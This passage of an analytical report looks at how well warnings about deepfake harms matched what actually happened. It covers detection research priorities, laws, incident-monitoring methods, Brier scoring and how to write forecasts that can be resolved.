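Even if the signal is real, it gives between two weeks and a year of notice, which is enough time for an education ministry to write to its schools but hardly enough to pass a law. Voice cloning had no single event to watch for, because the length of recording it required and its price both fell gradually. A forecaster would have had to choose thresholds in advance, such as one minute of recorded speech and a price well below what a frightened family might pay a scammer.

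### Where detection research went

Research on detecting deepfakes gives a rough idea of whether good warnings shaped preparation. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) compares what this research covered with the harm that hotlines, police and surveys have recorded. Forty keyword searches in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly work, returned 13,159 records. After removing off-topic, duplicate and rarely cited papers, Raza kept well-cited preprints and papers from major venues in machine learning, computer vision, speech and multimedia, which left 438 papers from 2017 to 2025. A program sorted them into categories by scoring words in their titles and abstracts.

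Of these papers, 389 addressed a particular threat. Raza classed 276 of them (71%) as work on face-swapped or animated videos of public figures, and 111 as work on synthetic speech, nearly all of it on ready-made recordings. One paper, from 2025, dealt with intimate images made by the victim's peers, another with fakes shared on messaging apps, and none with live calls. Raza also looked at 13 widely used benchmarks, which are shared collections of real and fake material used to test detectors. None contained intimate images of private people or tested detection during a call.

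Nobody checked the program's labels by hand, though Raza counted ties against the public-figure category. Even if every low-confidence label wrongly favoured that category, its share would still be about half. The search also found few papers from conferences on computer security and on how people use technology, where work on victims is more likely to appear.

The label "public figures" is also misleading. Ten of the 13 benchmarks have it, but Raza's descriptions mention public figures or celebrities for only two. Others show paid actors or faces found online. Most of this work is better described as research on altered faces, and the resulting detectors might in principle work on a video of a private person. But Raza found no paper that trained a detector on those benchmarks and tested it on intimate images, messaging apps or live calls.

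Raza offers three reasons for the mismatch:

- Papers are easier to publish if they use familiar benchmarks, because reviewers can compare the results with earlier ones.
- Researchers can collect and share altered videos of actors, but not fake nudes of private people or images of child abuse. Recordings of scam calls are held by telephone companies and the police.
- A single faked head of state brings headlines, hearings and calls for research proposals, while fake nudes and cloned voices mostly appear as totals in annual reports.

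The case is stronger for sexual images than for fraud. Raza calls voice-clone scams the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported loss and charts several years of rising AI-related complaints to the FBI. But the FBI's report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI, and it attributes far more of the AI-related losses to investment fraud than to distress calls.

Warnings influenced the research, but their number seems to have mattered more than their accuracy. Election deepfakes drew the most alarm, and Raza traces the field's priorities partly to the public-figure scenarios in Chesney and Citron's later law review article. Dodge had publicly named private women as the likely victims by January 2019, but the first paper on intimate images in Raza's collection came six years later. A better detector would have done little for many of these women, because the images harm them even when everyone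 knows they are fake.

### Did the warnings prevent an election disaster?

People who spent years preparing for election deepfakes can reply that their preparation prevented the disaster. Raza gives three answers to this objection. First, people caught the known fakes without detection software. Ordinary users and journalists spotted the Indonesian video of the dead dictator Suharto, fact-checkers flagged the Slovak recording from its context, and reporters and subpoenas led to the man behind the Biden robocall. Second, the large platforms' reports on 2024 don't describe detectors deployed widely enough to protect several national elections. Third, nobody has documented fakes that detectors suppressed and that would otherwise have done serious damage.

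The first two answers deal well with detection research, but they don't settle whether the warnings worked in other ways, such as by putting fact-checkers on alert or making campaign consultants nervous. The third requires too much evidence, because a consultant who was afraid to make a fake leaves no record of it.

The 2018 elections are better evidence against the objection. Election deepfakes were already scarce then, a year before Texas passed a law against them and before most platforms had rules, so years of preparation were not the reason. Preparation may have helped in 2024, but it isn't needed to explain why so little happened. Raza accepts that a disaster could still come, for instance in 2028, and argues only that this possibility doesn't justify devoting most of the effort to it now.

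### Laws and the harms they address

Legislators have mostly acted in the opposite order to the harms. The table compares four laws with the dates used above.

| Law | Harm | In force | Compared with first case | Compared with spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTECT Act, United States | Artificial images of child abuse | April 2003 | Nearly 20 years before | Over 21 years before |
| Texas law on election deepfakes | Faked politicians | September 2019 | 4 years before | 7 years before |
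| Take It Down Act, United States | Fake and real intimate images | May 2025 | 7 years 6 months after | 9 months after |
| European Union ban on undressing apps | Fake nudes | December 2026 | 7 years 5 months after | 2 years 4 months after |

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Prosecutors have begun to use it. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026, a blog post by an editor of the AI Incident Database, lists cases against men in New Jersey and Texas accused of publishing deepfake pornography. Some American states acted earlier, and Virginia did so as early as July 2019. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the EU's ban had begun to apply.

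Fake intimate images appeared before the other harms, but the national and European laws against them came last. One explanation is that politicians could easily imagine being the victims of an election deepfake. Congress acted early on child abuse images because it was extending an existing crime and prosecutors were asking for the change.

An early law doesn't guarantee protection. The best-known deepfake of the 2026 midterms showed a Senate candidate in Texas, the first state to pass a law against election deepfakes. But the long gap before the Take It Down Act left women whose faces appeared on r/deepfakes in 2018 with no federal law to rely on.

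### What incident monitoring can show

If nobody can predict when a harm will spread, the next best thing is to notice quickly when it does. Incident monitoring means collecting reports of harm and using them to estimate whether it is becoming more common. Raw counts are a poor guide to this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) shows an overall rise since 2020 in the number of AI incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor of press reports, but the OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

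Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct for such distortions. They took 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated March 2017 to September 2025, and worked in four steps:

1. They scaled up the latest months, because some reports arrive late. Since 2021 the database has picked up about 98% of the incidents within four months.
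2. They estimated how widely the tools were available, using the stars (public bookmarks) that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They let each star lose half its weight every two years.
3. They used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of public attention.
4. They calculated how many incidents to expect each month from these figures and the long-term trend, and had an algorithm look for dates when the difference between actual and expected incidents shifted.

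The algorithm found a lasting shift in March 2022. The database recorded about one incident every four months before the shift and an average of 6.5 a month afterwards. Abraham and colleagues call the later state "endemic", meaning that the harm persists at a high level.

The estimated date of this shift shouldn't be used to test whether new tools predict misuse. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to the face-swapping programs Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have come out in 2023, and the uncorrected counts stay near zero until then. When the team changed the settings, the main shift moved to as early as September 2021 or as late as January 2023, so any event in those sixteen months could look like the cause.

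Their tests of laws and platform rules have a similar problem. One of the 22 events they examined, a change to TikTok's rules in August 2020, appears to have reduced the risk. But the comparison covers the three months before and after the change, when the database was recording about one incident every four months. One or two news stories could have produced the result.

Abraham and colleagues also checked the approach against better data. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. The team found almost no relationship between these reports and the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, with a correlation of 0.12 where 1 would be a perfect match. When they sorted each month into a phase such as "rapid expansion", the two sources matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. No equivalent official record exists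 for deepfakes, so the deepfake results can't be checked in this way and may be just as far off. Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts in the field should make the final judgement, with the data as one input.

Editors' choices also affect the counts. In the August 2026 roundup, Atherton explains that a few reports about an election in Kosovo led to a deliberate search through older local coverage. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents added in those three months concern Kosovo, so the additions don't show how political deepfakes are distributed around the world.

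Deliberate crime is especially difficult to monitor. Mengesha and colleagues tried to establish whether deepfake investment scams became more dangerous for Americans between 2024 and 2025. The incidents they matched in the AI Incident Database implied between 23 and 970,166 victims in 2025. The FBI receives more complaints, but an older survey suggests that only about 5% of fraud victims complain to the government or a consumer body. Nobody counts failed attempts, because criminals don't report them and many targets hang up. Mengesha and colleagues therefore declined to say whether the danger per attempt had risen or fallen. Once a harm is common, as fake sexual images now are, they recommend public surveys and platform data over incident counts.

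Headlines can make strong claims from weak counts. In February, Atherton (2026) wrote in *AI Incident Roundup* that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, a Guardian headline called the blog post a "study" that had found fraud on an industrial scale.

### Scoring a forecast

A resolvable forecast is one worded so that everyone can agree afterwards whether it came true. If it also gives a probability, anyone can calculate its Brier score:

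(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely certain but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance to a widely seen deepfake of a candidate in 2018. None appeared, so they scored (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. A forecast of 90% would have scored 0.81.

Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest estimate. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*. If the true chance is 20% and a worried expert says 60% to get people's attention, the expected score doubles from 0.16 to 0.32.

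A forecast's score also depends on its date. Metaculus forecasters were asked whether a politician would blame a defeat on a deepfake. Their final probability of 1% has a Brier score of 0.0001, while the 80% reported for January 2024 scores 0.64. A fair assessment uses the probability from a time when people could still have acted on it.

Most warnings about deepfakes can't be scored. The tables on the six harms contain 25 warnings. Only three gave a deadline, and of those only the 2018 wager also specified an event that people could check. Even the bettors stated no probability, so none of the 25 has a Brier score.

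A forecaster has to decide beforehand what evidence will settle a forecast, because the same judgement can get a different score under a different rule. Suppose Schneier had written in May 2017 that there was a 40% chance that by the end of 2019 an insurer or police force would report a theft by a caller using a cloned voice. The British energy firm's insurer reported one in 2019, so the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.36. If the forecast had required proof that the caller used software, the answer would have been no, and the score would have been 0.16.

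### Writing misuse forecasts that people can use

How precise a forecast must be depends on the preparation it is meant to prompt. Some measures are cheap and stay useful for decades. A company can require a return call before any large transfer, and a school can decide how it will treat a pupil who makes a fake nude. A warning that the harm is possible is reason enough to take these measures. Hiring investigators or training every police officer costs money each year, so it requires an estimate of how likely the harm is by a given date.

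A forecaster should also pick a count that somebody already publishes and that doesn't depend on press coverage. The thresholds below are only illustrations, and each forecast still needs a probability.

| Usual warning | Version that could turn out wrong | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| AI videos of child abuse will multiply | The Internet Watch Foundation will count more than 10,000 in 2027 (3,443 in 2025) | The foundation's annual figures |
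| Cloned voices will rob more families | Reported AI-related losses to distress scams will exceed $25 million in 2027 (about $5 million in 2025) | The FBI's annual report |
| Anyone could become a victim of fake nudes | More than 4% of people will report being a victim in 2028 (2.2% in the ten-country survey) | The same survey, repeated with the same wording |
| Deepfakes will threaten the next election | By the end of 2028 a court in a G20 country will annul a national result because of a faked recording | The court's judgment |

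These versions also have faults. The foundation's count would rise if it hired more analysts, and the FBI's depends on whether victims mention AI. But forecasters know these faults in advance and can allow for them.

The forecaster can also tie a forecast to an event, which avoids having to guess when the event will happen. For example, they could estimate how many pupils will report fakes within a year of the release of a free phone app that animates a whole body from one photograph. It would also help to ask the same question about every harm on the list, since panels and forecasting sites asked about elections but neglected fakes of classmates. People who handle the existing crimes, such as teachers and bank fraud staff, are most likely to notice a missing question.

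Some recent exercises follow part of this advice. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. For 18 of the risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments carry on as they are. The forecast has a probability and a deadline, but a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. People could disagree in 2030 about whether an intangible harm had happened and how much of it was due to AI.

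The clearest example is the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its participants were AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. They estimated the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for particular years. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert's estimates depend on how fast AI improves by 2030:

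| Year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The FBI will publish the actual losses, so these forecasts are unusually easy to check. They may also be too low. Losses doubled between 2022 and 2025, and if they keep doubling every three years they will reach about $84 billion in 2031, more than the median expert expects even with rapid progress. The two scenarios make scoring harder, because nobody can tell before 2030 which one applies. The totals also don't separate frauds that use AI from those that don't.

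The same survey shows why the rule for settling a forecasting question matters. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because both models were already public.

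Once enough such questions have answers, organisers can find out whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the accuracy of forecasters in a 2022 contest, in which 169 people forecast threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Nobody can make that comparison for the panels that ranked AI crimes between 2018 and 2020, because they attached no probabilities to their scenarios.

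The institute's 2026 survey still had no questions about fake sexual images, and the FBI's loss figures would mostly miss them because few of the victims lose money.
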